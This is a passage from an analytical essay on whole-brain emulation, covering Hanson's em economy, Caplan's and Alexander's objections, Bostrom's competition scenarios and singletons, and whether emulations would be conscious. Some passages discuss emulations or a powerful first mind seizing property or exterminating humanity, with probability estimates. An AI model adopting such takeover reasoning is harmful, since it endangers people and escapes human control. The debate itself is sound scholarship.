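The same reasoning would apply if *V* were your values and *U* your neighbour's. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with happy lives inside a simulation, and Yudkowsky treats both as ways to lose everything of value. If they still held these views after careful reflection, they would be paperclippers relative to Yudkowsky. Classical utilitarians want as much net happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about a great deal in everyday life, but with unlimited power classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, and negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Ordinary selfishness raises the same problem even without philosophical disagreement, since Bob and Sally each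 want good things for themselves.

Carlsmith extends the reasoning until it looks absurd. Your own values might shift slightly after you read a book or have indigestion, so you could trust only yourself as you are right now. He doesn't accept this conclusion, and he thinks a great many people with such power would create something far better than a world of paperclips. Still, he argues that anyone who fears AI on these grounds has to explain why they don't apply to humans. One answer is that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but he calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another is that small differences in values are less destructive than the argument requires. That would be a reason to worry less about emulations, and also, to some extent, about a designed AI whose values are slightly off.

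Commenters on LessWrong disagree about how far this applies to ordinary life. One argues that if adding people with different values makes the world worse for you, then population growth must be bad for you, which seems false. Another replies that ordinary people share many concerns and care about each other, and that Carlsmith is talking about somebody who becomes dictator of the universe. The second commenter seems to read Carlsmith's main argument correctly, though the essay also mentions everyday selfishness. The difference matters for emulations because a large population of emulated people who trade and argue with one another would be more like population growth, while Bostrom's single self-improving upload would be the case Carlsmith describes.

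Another reply in the discussion is that one person's values can refer to another's. If Alice wants Bob to have whatever Bob wants, then giving Alice more power doesn't pull the world away from Bob's values, however hard she pursues her own. The commenter says only that such concern might survive reflection in the right person. Still, this is probably the best answer supporters of emulation have, because a decent donor already has some of this concern, and supporters doubt that anyone knows how to build it into a machine.

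Dearnaley says that almost all humans, himself included, are paperclippers relative to one another. He concludes that people should align an AI first, upload themselves afterwards, and have the AI enforce the law among them. His plan depends on designers succeeding at alignment. Salamon thinks they will probably fail, which is one reason she wants emulations first. Carlsmith is wary of judging either people or AIs by what they would do as ruler of the universe, a test that hardly anybody could pass. One commenter doesn't trust even himself with unlimited power and doubts that he could work out how to use it except among equals. If he is right, whether anything can still overrule the first very powerful mind matters more than whether that mind is copied or designed.

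## Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy of copied workers

Emulation could also go wrong without one mind gaining unlimited power. Robin Hanson has spent three decades describing a future in which no such mind takes over and nearly every emulated person has a job. His forecast is mostly about how competition for those jobs would affect pay, and what sort of people would get them.

### Why copying would continue until pay reached the minimum

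Hanson's 1994 essay describes an emulated contract lawyer when someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start without them. For simplicity, he assumes she doesn't care whether there are more people like her. He thinks she might well agree if she expected the copy to find life worth living. The copy could practise law from the first day, so whether it would find life worth living depends largely on what contract lawyers earn.

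The copy wouldn't need any savings, because a lender could pay for the hardware and take repayments out of the copy's wages. The lawyer might still agree if the remaining wages paid for a life she found acceptable. The copy could start repaying at once, since it needs no upbringing. Lenders could protect themselves by refusing loans to a whole copy clan if any member had deliberately defaulted, or by lending to the clan as a single borrower. The number of emulated lawyers could then grow as fast as factories built hardware and investors provided the money.

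Every extra lawyer makes legal work a little cheaper. A lawyer who disliked the competition could refuse to be copied, but her refusal would hardly affect the wage if others accepted. Hanson allows that most emulations might refuse. His argument requires only that a few accept, enough that they can't conspire to keep wages high. They would keep making copies until the wage fell to about the lowest that any capable emulation would take. By then many of the original lawyers would be out of work, even though there would be more lawyers than ever, and a large fraction of the profession might be copies of one person.

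As an invented example, suppose lawyers earn 100 an hour and an emulation needs 5 an hour to pay for hardware, energy and any loan. Suppose also that the wage falls with the square root of the number of lawyers, so that *n* times as many lawyers each earn 100/√*n*. If some capable emulation will work for bare costs, copying continues until the wage reaches 5, when there are 400 times as many lawyers. Each lawyer then earns a twentieth of the old wage, but the profession as a whole earns 20 times as much. All of that income goes to keeping the lawyers running, so 5 an hour is their subsistence wage.

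In the same example, the owners of whatever the lawyers work with, such as firms and buildings, gain far more than each original lawyer loses. If the wage equals what the last lawyer hired adds to output, total output is 200√*n*, which rises from 200 to 4,000. Lawyers receive half of it before and after, and the owners receive the other half, which grows from 100 to 2,000. For each original lawyer who loses 95 an hour, the owners gain 1,900. They could easily compensate her, which is roughly why Hanson says the change could make almost everyone better off, but the model doesn't require them to.

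The final wage of 5 doesn't depend on the square root. If the wage were inversely proportional to the number of lawyers, copying would stop at 20 times the original number and the profession's total pay would stay at 100. If it were inversely proportional to the square of the number, copying would stop at about 4.5 times and total pay would drop to about 22. Total output still rises, because each extra lawyer adds something, but workers as a group may not share in the gain.

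What the least demanding worker will accept matters more. If every lawyer insisted on 10 an hour to have some money to spare, copying would stop at 100 times the original number. If even one capable lawyer were willing to live on 5, copying would continue to 400 times the original number, and the others would have to accept 5 or leave the profession.

Several things could slow this process or stop it early. The first emulations would lack ordinary bodies, so Hanson thinks janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. Most people learn a job largely by working alongside others, which takes time even for a fast thinker. A huge family of near-identical workers might lack the variety that creative trades need, although clients in a trade like contract law might value knowing exactly what they were getting. If a trade required expensive training, the clan that paid for it could limit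 how many copies it made and charge more than its running costs, as a software company does, but this would protect wages only until another clan learned the trade.

People who live on their wages and own little would lose badly. Hanson suggested letting them trade part of their future wages for shares in investment funds before emulations arrived. Failing that, he preferred to tax emulations and copies rather than ban them, and to give the money to the people who lost out. He admitted in a footnote that, if each copy is counted separately, this would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

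The copies would be poor too, but Hanson doesn't think this wrongs them. Parents choose to have children even though they would be richer without them, and the lawyer has likewise chosen many poorer copies over a single richer one. This argument seems right for the lawyer, but less clearly right for a copy made ten years later, who inherits the debt from predecessors who agreed to the arrangement when wages were higher.

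### The society in *The Age of Em*

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that emulations have become cheap and asks what standard results in economics, physics and other fields imply about the resulting world. He usually assumes competitive markets and little regulation. Governments could keep wages from falling by restricting copying, but he thinks that would take strong global coordination and a level of surveillance that is hard to manage.

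Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 people have been scanned to compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful small changes to emulated minds. Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans of copies, each known to everybody by a single name, such as "John". He told the science writer John Horgan in the interview *When Simulations Replace Reality* that most emulations would descend from a few hundred people. The first scans would destroy the brain, and the donors would be people at the height of their careers. Hanson compares the typical worker to today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists in how elite they would be.

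Short-lived copies like those Shulman describes, which Hanson calls "spurs", would do most of the work. A spur often works for about an hour, and the clan may retire it afterwards instead of deleting it. Hanson estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three. Part of the saving comes from not running workers during their time off. A permanent worker who works 12 hours a day also needs hardware for the other 12, so each hour of work takes two hours of running time. A spur made from a rested copy doesn't need the extra running time, but the original learns nothing from the spur's experience.

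*Book Review*, a long essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, describes a further version. An employer gives one emulation a holiday every day and each morning makes a thousand copies of it, which work for 24 hours before the employer deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of almost constant holiday, while the company has 99.9 per cent of its emulations at work. Hanson thinks emulations would see the end of a short-lived copy, or spur, as choosing not to remember part of their lives, rather than as a death.

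The typical emulation would run at 1,000 times human speed. Hardware cost is roughly proportional to speed, so an hour's worth of thought costs about the same whether it takes an hour or a few seconds, and running faster doesn't by itself lower the subsistence wage. But speed does limit how far apart emulations can live and still talk naturally in virtual reality, because signals must take less time than their reactions. A human reaction time of a tenth of a second becomes a tenth of a millisecond at this speed. Light travels only 30 kilometres in that time, enough for a round trip between emulations 15 kilometres apart. Hanson therefore expects a few enormous, dense cities. Cooling pipes would take up about half their volume, and the hardware might run at close to the boiling point of water.

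Emulations in those cities would work most of the time but spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. Hanson says they need not suffer hunger, sickness or exhaustion, despite being poor. After a few centuries of experience, a mind would become too inflexible to compete with younger ones and would have to retire. Retirement could be very cheap, because a worker who slowed from 1,000 times human speed to human speed would need about a thousandth of the hardware.

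Hanson chooses one month as the economy's doubling time. Caplan quotes one of his arguments for this figure, which is that some 3D printers can print about half their own parts in three days. If the other half took as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about a week, and if it took ten times as long, in about five weeks. Today's economies can't grow this fast because they would run out of workers, but factories in Hanson's economy can make workers too. Hanson also argues from history that the growth rate jumped when farming replaced foraging and again when industry replaced farming, and that another jump of similar size would give a doubling time of between a week and a month.

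A similar comparison with past eras suggests that the whole period would last only a year or two. To people running at the typical speed, it would seem like one or two thousand years. Hanson doesn't claim to know what would come afterwards.

Ordinary humans could no longer earn wages. They would live away from the cities on returns from property and shares in the new economy, and Hanson says emulations would feel gratitude towards them but not respect. An economy that doubled every month would grow 4,096-fold in a year, so even a small investment would grow enormously if its returns kept pace. Humans would own a shrinking share of all wealth, but the amount they owned would grow. Anyone who owned nothing when wages collapsed would need help from relatives, charity or the state, so Hanson advises people to diversify out of wages early.

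### The kind of person who gets copied

Employers who can choose among donors will prefer those who do good work for little money. Hanson therefore expects selection to favour capable people who "value life even when life is hard or short", and who don't much mind if a copy runs out of money and loses its hardware. Lenders would speed this up by looking for such people in advance. People who were reluctant to copy themselves would decline in number, but those who made copies just for the pleasure of having them would waste money and also lose out in the long run. Hanson expects the successful clans to be careful investors who spend little on luxuries.

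In the book, Hanson expects the typical worker to be conscientious, religious, married, agreeable and hard to upset, because productive people today tend to have these traits. He also expects most workers to be at least 50 in subjective years, and he associates greater age with less lying, less crime and more trust.

This differs from selfishness, which means putting one's own interests far ahead of other people's. The person Hanson describes works 12 hours a day for bare upkeep and agrees to end after an hour so that her clan can save on hardware. Someone might do this out of devotion to the clan, religious duty or love of the work. A greedy person might do well in such an economy for a while, but greedy people usually want more than subsistence.

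However, the traits that employers pay for don't include concern for outsiders. The woman who works long hours and gets on well with her team may be kind to everyone, or she may care about no one outside the firm. If both types produce the same contracts at the same price, selection on price and quality won't favor either. Hanson's list is reassuring about everyday crime and office quarrels, but much less so about whether these people would be indifferent to a slow human who can do nothing useful for them, which is what worries people who fear being forgotten.

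Steve Fuller made a similar point in a review of the book. People who care about each other often treat animals badly, and Fuller thinks emulations could come to find human needs as hard to relate to as people find the needs of animals. Hanson replies that people usually identify more with their ancestors than with their descendants, so for the early period he worries more that humans won't recognise emulations as their own kind. But he accepts that, with enough change, emulations could eventually regard humans roughly as we regard animals.

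### Caplan's objection that the workers would be slaves

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, thinks the book describes the wrong people. He asks why employers who can choose a handful of donors from all of humanity wouldn't choose the most robot-like ones, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who serve without complaint. If he is right, most of the book's detail would be wrong, because Hanson's predictions about friendship, clans and politics rely on emulations behaving like ordinary humans.

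He also expects owners to treat the copies as slaves. Most people wouldn't regard an emulation as human, and the law would reflect that. In a post on the economics site Econlib (2016), he describes how an owner could exploit this. Masters have had to offer slaves some rewards partly because they can't tell what a person is capable of. An owner of emulations could make a few dozen copies of a worker, threaten them with death if they did badly, and see how much they achieved. The owner would then know what every other copy could do and could punish any that did less.

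Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that emulated slaves are possible, but that there's no good reason to expect most emulations to be slaves. Most people in history haven't been slaves, even when competition was fierce. Threats of pain seem to work only for routine, physical labour, and employers who want creativity or initiative mostly use other methods. Hanson thinks the best comparison for an emulated worker is one of the few hundred most productive people alive, and he doubts that torture would make such a person more productive in the long run.

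Caplan doesn't accept the evidence, because research on motivating workers mostly studies people who can resign. Employers who hurt free workers will lose them, so the fact that few employers do this doesn't show that it would fail with people who can't leave. His counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did very demanding work in fear of execution. Hanson answers that slaves under Stalin and the Nazis were not generally known for their output. He also read up on the economics of slavery and posted a summary. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the blogger Bradley Hansen (2016), who had no idea what an em was, replied that some of the summary's statements were wrong and others open to dispute.

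Hanson's better argument in the book is that owning slaves brings little profit when wages are low. In the invented example, a free lawyer earns 5 an hour and costs 5 an hour to run, so an owner who paid only her upkeep would save nothing. The remaining motive for slavery is to get more work out of her than she would give freely. If fear raised her output by a tenth without other costs, competition would favour the cruel owner. The disagreement therefore depends on whether fear makes skilled workers more productive over long periods, and the case of a few hundred Soviet physicists is weak evidence either way.

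In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson also argues that because the first scans would kill the donor, donors must either expect their copies to be treated well or die against their will. This gives the first donors some bargaining power before the scan. Afterwards, their copies' treatment depends on somebody enforcing the bargain, and it wouldn't protect a donor who was too trusting or the victim of a theft.

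The two economists tried to settle part of this by checking the text. Hanson reports in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that Caplan had said at least 90 per cent of the book's details would be wrong if the workers were docile slaves. Hanson challenged him to go through five random pages. Caplan judged 80 per cent of the details wrong. Hanson counted 63 per cent from the same list of complaints, and attributed half of those to Caplan taking "robot-like" too literally. For example, Caplan had assumed that emulations would never disagree with each other.

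Hanson replies that work has changed people before without making them unrecognisable. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850, and we can still understand their lives by comparing them with our own. He seems right that an obedient, very hard-working person is still a person, with friends and opinions. Caplan's question about who chooses the donors is harder to answer. The traits Hanson expects employers to want include a willingness to put up with a lot, and a buyer who could choose from eight billion people might find someone far more submissive than the workers in the book.

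If Caplan is right, the main danger from emulation is that people would harm the emulations. He is fairly optimistic about the rest of humanity, because he thinks workers selected for docility would not threaten it, even in the long run.

### Whether the boom would be good for humans

Caplan is less cheerful than Hanson about the future Hanson describes. He points out that emulations would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of emulations had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property, Caplan puts the chance over a human year at about 40 per cent, which would take roughly 100 generations. At the typical speed of 1,000 times human speed, and with 25 years to a generation, a human year contains 40 generations, so the chance is 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18 per cent, rising to about 33 per cent over two years. The 0.5 per cent is invented and could easily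 be much too high or too low, but the calculation shows that a peace that seems durable to emulations could be short for humans.

Hanson says Caplan read him as more reassuring than he meant to be. He calls a peaceful retirement for humans "a reasonable hope", based on shared laws and markets, and offers few guarantees even for the year or two the era would last. Caplan (2016) replied that he hadn't asked for guarantees, and that he had argued emulations would probably wipe humans out within a year.

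They returned to the subject that autumn in a public debate at the Soho Forum. Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson put the chance of emulations exterminating mankind within a year of their creation at 30 per cent. Hanson commented below the post that he had meant to say at most 30 per cent. That is a much milder claim, but the number is still striking from the scenario's best-known advocate, and people who cite his forecast as reassuring should mention it.

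Caplan's other economic objection is to the book's forecast of monthly doubling, which he calls its "single craziest claim". He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's present growth rate. A factory that could copy itself in a month would still need land, permits and raw materials, and zoning alone could delay it. Emulations might also be bad at some essential task, and everyone would then have to wait for humans to do it.

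Hanson responds that the same argument would have ruled out the earlier jumps in growth, each of which raised the rate more than fiftyfold. He accepts that regulation and shortages could delay the start of the new economy, but he thinks some city or country would eventually remove the obstacles, since doing so might let it quickly dominate the world. His reply seems reasonable about zoning, but it is less convincing about physical limits, because two earlier jumps are very little evidence of how large the next one could be.

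The growth rate matters a great deal to humans. In Hanson's forecast, their wages disappear, but their investments grow so fast that even small shareholders soon become rich. Alexander says the economy now doubles about every 15 years. If emulations only halved that time, investments would still take more than seven years to double. Wages might also fall more slowly, since slower growth means fewer new computers for emulations to run on. But the fall in wages might not slow as much as investment growth, and people with small savings could struggle for a couple of decades.

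### Alexander's objection that the workers would stop being people

Alexander enjoyed the book and accepts much of its economics. He mainly objects that Hanson doesn't take his argument far enough. If competition rewards people who care about little except work, and engineers can adjust minds, he sees no reason the engineers would stop while workers still go on holiday and fall in love.

Crude versions of the tools he has in mind already exist. Some antidepressants reduce sexual desire, and stimulants hold a person's attention on a task. Side effects limit how doctors can use them now, but an emulation has no heart or liver to damage, and saved copies make experiments easy. Alexander then imagines employers controlling the parts of the brain that produce pleasure, so that workers would never think, or want to think, about anything but their task. Employers could do this even if 99 per cent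 of people were horrified, by copying the 1 per cent who didn't mind.

Alexander compares the result to an economy in which companies run by algorithms buy and sell only to each other, an idea he associates with the philosopher Nick Land. These companies might build mines and factories and even reach other planets, with none of it being for anyone's benefit. Alexander calls this the "Ascended Economy" and sees almost no interesting difference between it and a world of fully adjusted emulations. Hanson points out that our ancestors would have hated our way of life. Alexander grants in reply that his own values may be provincial and arbitrary, but says that they are his and that he would make great sacrifices to defend them.

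Hanson thinks this shows too little respect for what human minds are good at. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he argues that people who take breaks get more done, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities, and that workers who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. Love and sex, he says, help to keep relationships going. He adds that Alexander writes long, careful essays despite a demanding full-time job, so an emulation economy would want many copies of him much as he is. Hanson thinks anyone who admires such people should be able to see value in emulated ones.

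This argument is a good reply to the picture of drugged workers in the early years, when engineers would understand little about the minds they were changing. But it defends curiosity and friendship only because they are useful. If someone found a change that kept the useful daydreaming and removed the longing for a different life, employers would have no reason under this argument to refuse it. Hanson says he isn't offering long-term assurances and that it is reasonable to worry about what people might lose. In the book, he allows for reduced interest in art, sex or parenting, though he considers the complete loss of a major human capacity unlikely.

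Alexander's objection also seems harder to answer than Caplan's. Hanson can argue that frightened people do poor creative work, but that argument doesn't apply to an employer who controls what workers enjoy and so doesn't need to frighten them.

### Will emulations come first?

Hanson's forecast depends on emulations arriving while people still do most of the world's work. He expected them within perhaps a century of 2016 and thought that other forms of AI would by then be less than halfway to human ability. He is modest about the forecast. Alexander quotes him as expecting his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent without that condition. If the analysis were worthless when those assumptions failed, the figures would suggest about a one-in-three chance that the assumptions hold, but this estimate is loose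 because both figures are minimums.

Hanson based part of his case for slow AI on asking experienced researchers how far their own fields had advanced. They typically told him that the past 20 years had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human ability, a rate at which the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Alexander objects that AI researchers in formal surveys gave much earlier dates, usually less than 50 years away, and that Hanson apparently never asked neuroscientists the same question about emulation. He also argues that engineers rarely develop a technology by copying biology. They built cars without imitating muscle, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane didn't flap its wings.

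Hanson calls the likelihood of his scenario an auxiliary topic and claims less expertise on it. The writer Calum Chace thought Hanson was dogmatic in his confidence that AI progress would be slow. Hanson replied in *Chace on Age of Em* that expecting one event first is no more dogmatic than expecting the other. This answers the charge but adds no evidence for his view.

Hanson (2026) presented the scenario to a meeting of the Foresight Institute in Puerto Rico under the book's title, *The Age of EM*. This shows that he still considers it worth explaining, though not necessarily that he still expects emulations to arrive before designed AI. His plainest statement about timing is in the undated *When Will Computers Be Smarter Than Humans*, where he told the news site The Blaze that artificial general intelligence, meaning designed AI with the full range of human abilities, probably won't arrive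 until 2150. The book expects emulations "within perhaps a century", which would put them first by several decades.

He explains there why impressive demonstrations don't change his mind. In 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, he read about some new ones, concluded that human-level AI must be near, and left for Silicon Valley, where he spent nine years on AI research. He was wrong, and he says similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. His story is a good reason to distrust demonstrations, but a weaker reason to distrust systems that customers already pay for, since an employer can measure how much work those do.

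The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* disagrees with Hanson about whether brain emulation or human-level AI will come first. It reports that experts expect human brain emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest if AI doesn't speed up the research, and that by emulation they generally mean running a brain for a few seconds. It finds essentially no overlap between these dates and the dates people expect for human-level AI.

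The memo's costs are an even bigger problem for Hanson's wage model. Its full range is 20,000 to 80,000 dollars an hour, which comes to 4,000 to 16,000 dollars per hour of thought at its top speed-up of about five. Hardware would have to become 40 to 160 times cheaper before a copy could break even as a lawyer earning 100 dollars an hour, and about 800 to 3,200 times cheaper to reach the example's wage of 5 dollars an hour. Hanson did assume cheap emulations, and computers may well improve that much, but designed AI would benefit from better computers too. If it could do the lawyer's work for 1 dollar an hour, nobody would pay 5 dollars for an emulation, and the copying would never start.

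In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson replies that it would be crazy to assume one team will suddenly invent an AI that can do everything. If AI improves gradually and unevenly, emulated people should still be better at some jobs whenever they appear, and he considers his scenario pretty relevant even if they earn only 10 per cent of the world's income. This is a much smaller claim than the one in the book, where emulations do most of the work. It also requires the remaining jobs to pay enough to cover the hardware. People might pay a great deal for a copy of one particular surgeon or friend, but that would be a luxury trade, and the pressure on everyone else's wages would come from the designed AI.

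## The case that competition would remove what people care about

Hanson's forecast covers a year or two of human time, and he doesn't claim to know what would follow. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) asks where competition among copied minds might lead if nobody stopped it. He argues that if some minds make more copies of themselves than others do, minds like them will become more common, and whatever slowed the others down will become rare. Love, play and perhaps feeling itself could disappear this way even if there were no tyrant and everyone behaved decently and unselfishly.

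Evolution has turned microbes into minds, but this is weak evidence that things would go better in future, as many people would expect. Bostrom points out that nobody lives on the planets where evolution went badly. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of planets, the inhabitants of the rest would still look back on an unbroken record of progress. Even if progress was likely in the past, minds that can copy and rebuild themselves would compete under very different conditions.

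### Work without fun, and work without anybody

In the milder of Bostrom's two scenarios, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are still conscious. Humans enjoy jokes, games, dancing, friendship and raising children for their own sake, and these tastes once helped their ancestors leave descendants. Bostrom sees no guarantee that such tastes will keep helping. The most successful emulations might be those who do nothing but dull work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

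The "Mindless Outsourcers" scenario goes further. In it, engineers learn to separate the parts of an emulated mind and connect them to parts of other minds. An emulation who rarely does accounts could hire an arithmetic module when she needs one. Later she might hire a better language module, and then an executive module that reads her goals and makes her decisions. Someone who insisted on doing her own thinking, like someone who knits his own cardigans, might enjoy it but would be less efficient than her competitors. Eventually the economy might consist of modules that combine for a job and separate afterwards, without any combination amounting to a person.

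Bostrom compares such combinations to a company, which most people assume has no feelings beyond those of its staff. A world containing only these combinations could be rich and technically brilliant, with nobody to enjoy it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he called this "a Disneyland with no children". Alexander took up the phrase in *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014).

Bostrom doesn't claim that either scenario will happen. Modules might work well only with the other modules they developed alongside, in which case roughly human-sized minds would survive. But he sees no strong reason to count on this, since a human-like mind may be the best design only when minds are made of neurons.

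Bostrom also considers whether fun might survive as a way of showing off. A peacock's tail signals health because only a healthy bird can maintain one, and wit or dancing may likewise signal a healthy brain. He doubts that this would preserve such activities. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, and emulations could reproduce without mating. They could also hire auditors to inspect a mind directly, much as lenders now rely on bank statements rather than an applicant's expensive watch. Some displays also aren't worth preserving, such as the contests in which Kwakiutl chiefs on the Pacific coast of North America publicly destroyed their own wealth.

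### How quickly a small advantage adds up

Selection hasn't done this to people yet partly because they reproduce slowly. Bostrom notes that a man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could. Hardly anyone wants as many children as possible, because human desires evolved before sperm banks existed and haven't had time to adapt. Emulations could remove this delay, and Bostrom thinks their population might double in days.

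An invented example shows how much the length of a generation matters. One lineage of emulations spends everything it can on making copies and doubles every generation. Another spends a tenth of its resources on things it enjoys and grows 1.8-fold. Suppose the first lineage starts as 1 emulation in 1,000. The ratio of the first lineage to the second rises by a factor of 2/1.8 each generation, so they are equal in size when (2/1.8)^*n* = 999, or after about 66 generations. That takes about 1,650 years if a generation lasts 25 years, but only five and a half years if it lasts a month. After another 66 generations, the second lineage makes up about 1 emulation in 1,000.

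People who had 1,650 years to notice the change could argue about it, pass laws and change their minds, but five and a half years would give them little more than one parliamentary term to do so.

But the example assumes unlimited room. By the time the two lineages were equal in size, the total population would be more than 10^17 times its original size. Bostrom notes that even colonising space at the speed of light couldn't keep up with exponential growth for long. After growth stopped, the strivers could gain only by taking hardware from the hobbyists. The ratio of strivers to hobbyists might keep rising as before if everyone rented hardware and it went to the highest bidder, but it would stay the same if the hobbyists owned their hardware and the law protected them.

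Hanson's era might also end before the strivers outnumbered the hobbyists. Two years of monthly doublings is only 24 generations, after which the strivers would still be just over 1 per cent of the population. That result depends heavily on the size of their advantage, though. If the hobbyists spent half their resources on enjoyment, they wouldn't grow at all, and the strivers would overtake them in 10 generations.

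Bostrom would call it a disaster even if the hobbyists kept everything they owned and their numbers never fell. Their share of the world would still shrink, and the strivers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. Someone who cares mainly about the people already alive may find this loss much less upsetting than he does.

### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could prevent it

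Bostrom sees two possible remedies. One is to prevent such strivers from appearing. Software could prevent random errors by checking that each copy is identical to the original before running it. But minds also change as they learn, and combining modules or adding new abilities can have surprising results. Preventing all such changes might require society to forbid experiments altogether. Even then, some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to have more copies, so strivers would exist from the start.

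The other remedy is to change what succeeds. In the invented example, a government could take a tenth of what the strivers spend on copying. Both lineages would then grow 1.8-fold, and the strivers would remain 1 in 1,000. Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to a ban because single-minded workers, and even unfeeling ones, can be useful to everyone else.

He doubts that a free market would do this unaided. The strivers might become powerful enough to rob the hobbyists or get laws passed in their favour. Some hobbyists, or their copies, might turn into strivers. There is also a free-rider problem. A million people might want the distant future to contain music lovers, but each would see that her contribution made no difference and spend the money on something else.

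The tax has to apply everywhere, because a country that imposed it alone would grow 1.8-fold while its neighbour doubled, and would eventually have to repeal the tax or become irrelevant. If it foresaw this, it might repeal the tax early. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. He defines a singleton as a single decision-making power at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own rule.

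Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a world dictatorship, but also a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a widely shared moral code that enforces itself, so his conclusion is less drastic than it sounds. It is also partly true by definition, because almost any worldwide arrangement that reliably held back competition would qualify. The substantial claim is that separate powers with different rules couldn't protect leisure for long. Whether that is true depends on how quickly faster growth gives one power an advantage over its neighbours.

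A reader of *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, suggests treating each copy family as one citizen. The family would get one vote and one basic income and would have to support all its copies, so reckless copying would make only that family poorer. Another reader replies that efficient families could still take resources from others by force, hacking or politics, and that any power able to stop them would again be a singleton.

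Bostrom also admits that a singleton might be worse than the problem, because an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. He thinks there is another, riskier way for the hobbyists to survive. In a war among many factions, some hobbyists might join the winning side, and if advanced minds can bind themselves permanently to an alliance, the winners couldn't abandon them afterwards.

### Whether the new values would be a loss

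Hanson agrees with Bostrom about much of the process, including the loss of pleasures that use more resources than they help produce. In his 1994 essay, he suggests that the desire for children may be the hardest value to change, but that children would usually be a poor investment when an adult copy is available immediately. Like Bostrom, he thinks present human desires differ from those evolution would favour, and he suggests that falling populations in Europe are a temporary aberration.

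But he is much less gloomy about the result, because he expects the emulations to value their lives and thinks almost everyone could gain. People who didn't want to be copied could still leave "a rich but marginalized lineage". He and Bostrom could agree on exactly how emulations would live and work, and still disagree about whether that would be good.

Bostrom and Hanson judge the future by different standards. Bostrom asks whether it would be worthwhile from our present point of view. Hanson advises readers to look at it first from its residents' point of view, and to hear what they would criticise about us. In a passage reprinted in *Superintelligence 18*, he compares people who reject such a future to parents who disown a child. In his example, a father whose son refuses to fight for his country should ask whether patriotism is one of the father's own core values or just an opinion he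 picked up. Hanson accepts that someone might study the age of emulations in detail and still want to disown it, and says he couldn't confidently call that person wrong.

This is good advice, but the residents' approval isn't a reason to think that nothing valuable has been lost. If competition keeps the people who like a way of life and removes the rest, the survivors will like it almost regardless of what it is. Their contentment is still a good reason to think they aren't suffering.

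Alexander is irritated by the related argument that, because our ancestors wrongly disapproved of racial equality, we should approve in advance of whatever our descendants come to value. He thinks people who argue this are picturing values slightly more progressive than their own. He recalls a science fiction story about a future society that had legalised rape and regarded objectors as bigots. Readers were furious with the author for imagining it, which suggests that their approval of future values had limits. Still, he admits that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to people who are truly happy working 18 hours a day.

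Hanson's best reply is that the argument for fearing changed values would also apply to our ordinary descendants. Hanson (2012) argued in a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon, that their concerns depend little on how artificial our descendants are. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, develops the point in response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI. He argues that if we should expect no joy or value from minds that selection or training has changed, we should fear our ordinary descendants too. He thinks joy is probably common among possible minds.

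Some people replied to Hanson that AI would change faster than other descendants. He doesn't see why clock time should matter, rather than how much the creatures themselves experience. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation would experience 83 years in a month, so 66 monthly generations would be a very long history to the emulations. But a living person sharing the world with them would have five and a half years to adjust, so clock time does matter to that person. Hanson is right that value drift isn't unique to machines, although someone who accepts this could worry about both kinds of descendant.

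Hanson's own values became clearer when Caplan asked him to rate some possible futures from 0 (worst) to 10 (best), in an exchange that Econlib (2016) published. He gave 2 to a future in which humans continue without any AI until they die out naturally, 5 to one that reaches the age of emulations, and 4.9 to the same future if biological humans go extinct a year later. The extinction lowered his rating by a thirtieth as much as reaching the age of emulations raised it.

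Caplan was appalled, and wrote that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened and that even an infinite number of emulations wouldn't make up for it. Hanson replied that a tenth of a point is a huge harm if the value of the whole future is huge. He thinks Caplan gives moral importance to the kind of atoms a mind is made of.

Hanson is rating the value of the whole future, including emulated lives, while Caplan gives those lives little or no weight beside the loss of humanity. Neither is making a mistake about economics. Bostrom agrees with Hanson that it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, but he cares more about what kind of lives the future contains. Hanson could therefore consider a world of contented drudges a success, while Bostrom could consider it a severe loss. Hanson and Bostrom should find it easier to agree about a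 world where nobody is conscious, because nobody there could find life worth living.

### If the emulations felt nothing

In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, considers this the biggest risk of uploading. He worries that copying a brain might fail to copy its consciousness. Some theories hold that consciousness arises from how the brain's parts interact, so an emulation with the same interactions would probably be conscious, but the science is far from settled. Baum adds that emulations on different hardware might be conscious but have worse emotions than ours.

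It would be difficult to test whether an emulation is conscious. As Hanson says, an accurate emulation must act as if it feels, because it acts like the original person, and so many people will believe that it does. It would say it was conscious whether or not it was. If emulations were not conscious, people could replace themselves with them one by one, believing that they would survive, and no complaint or change in behaviour would reveal the mistake.

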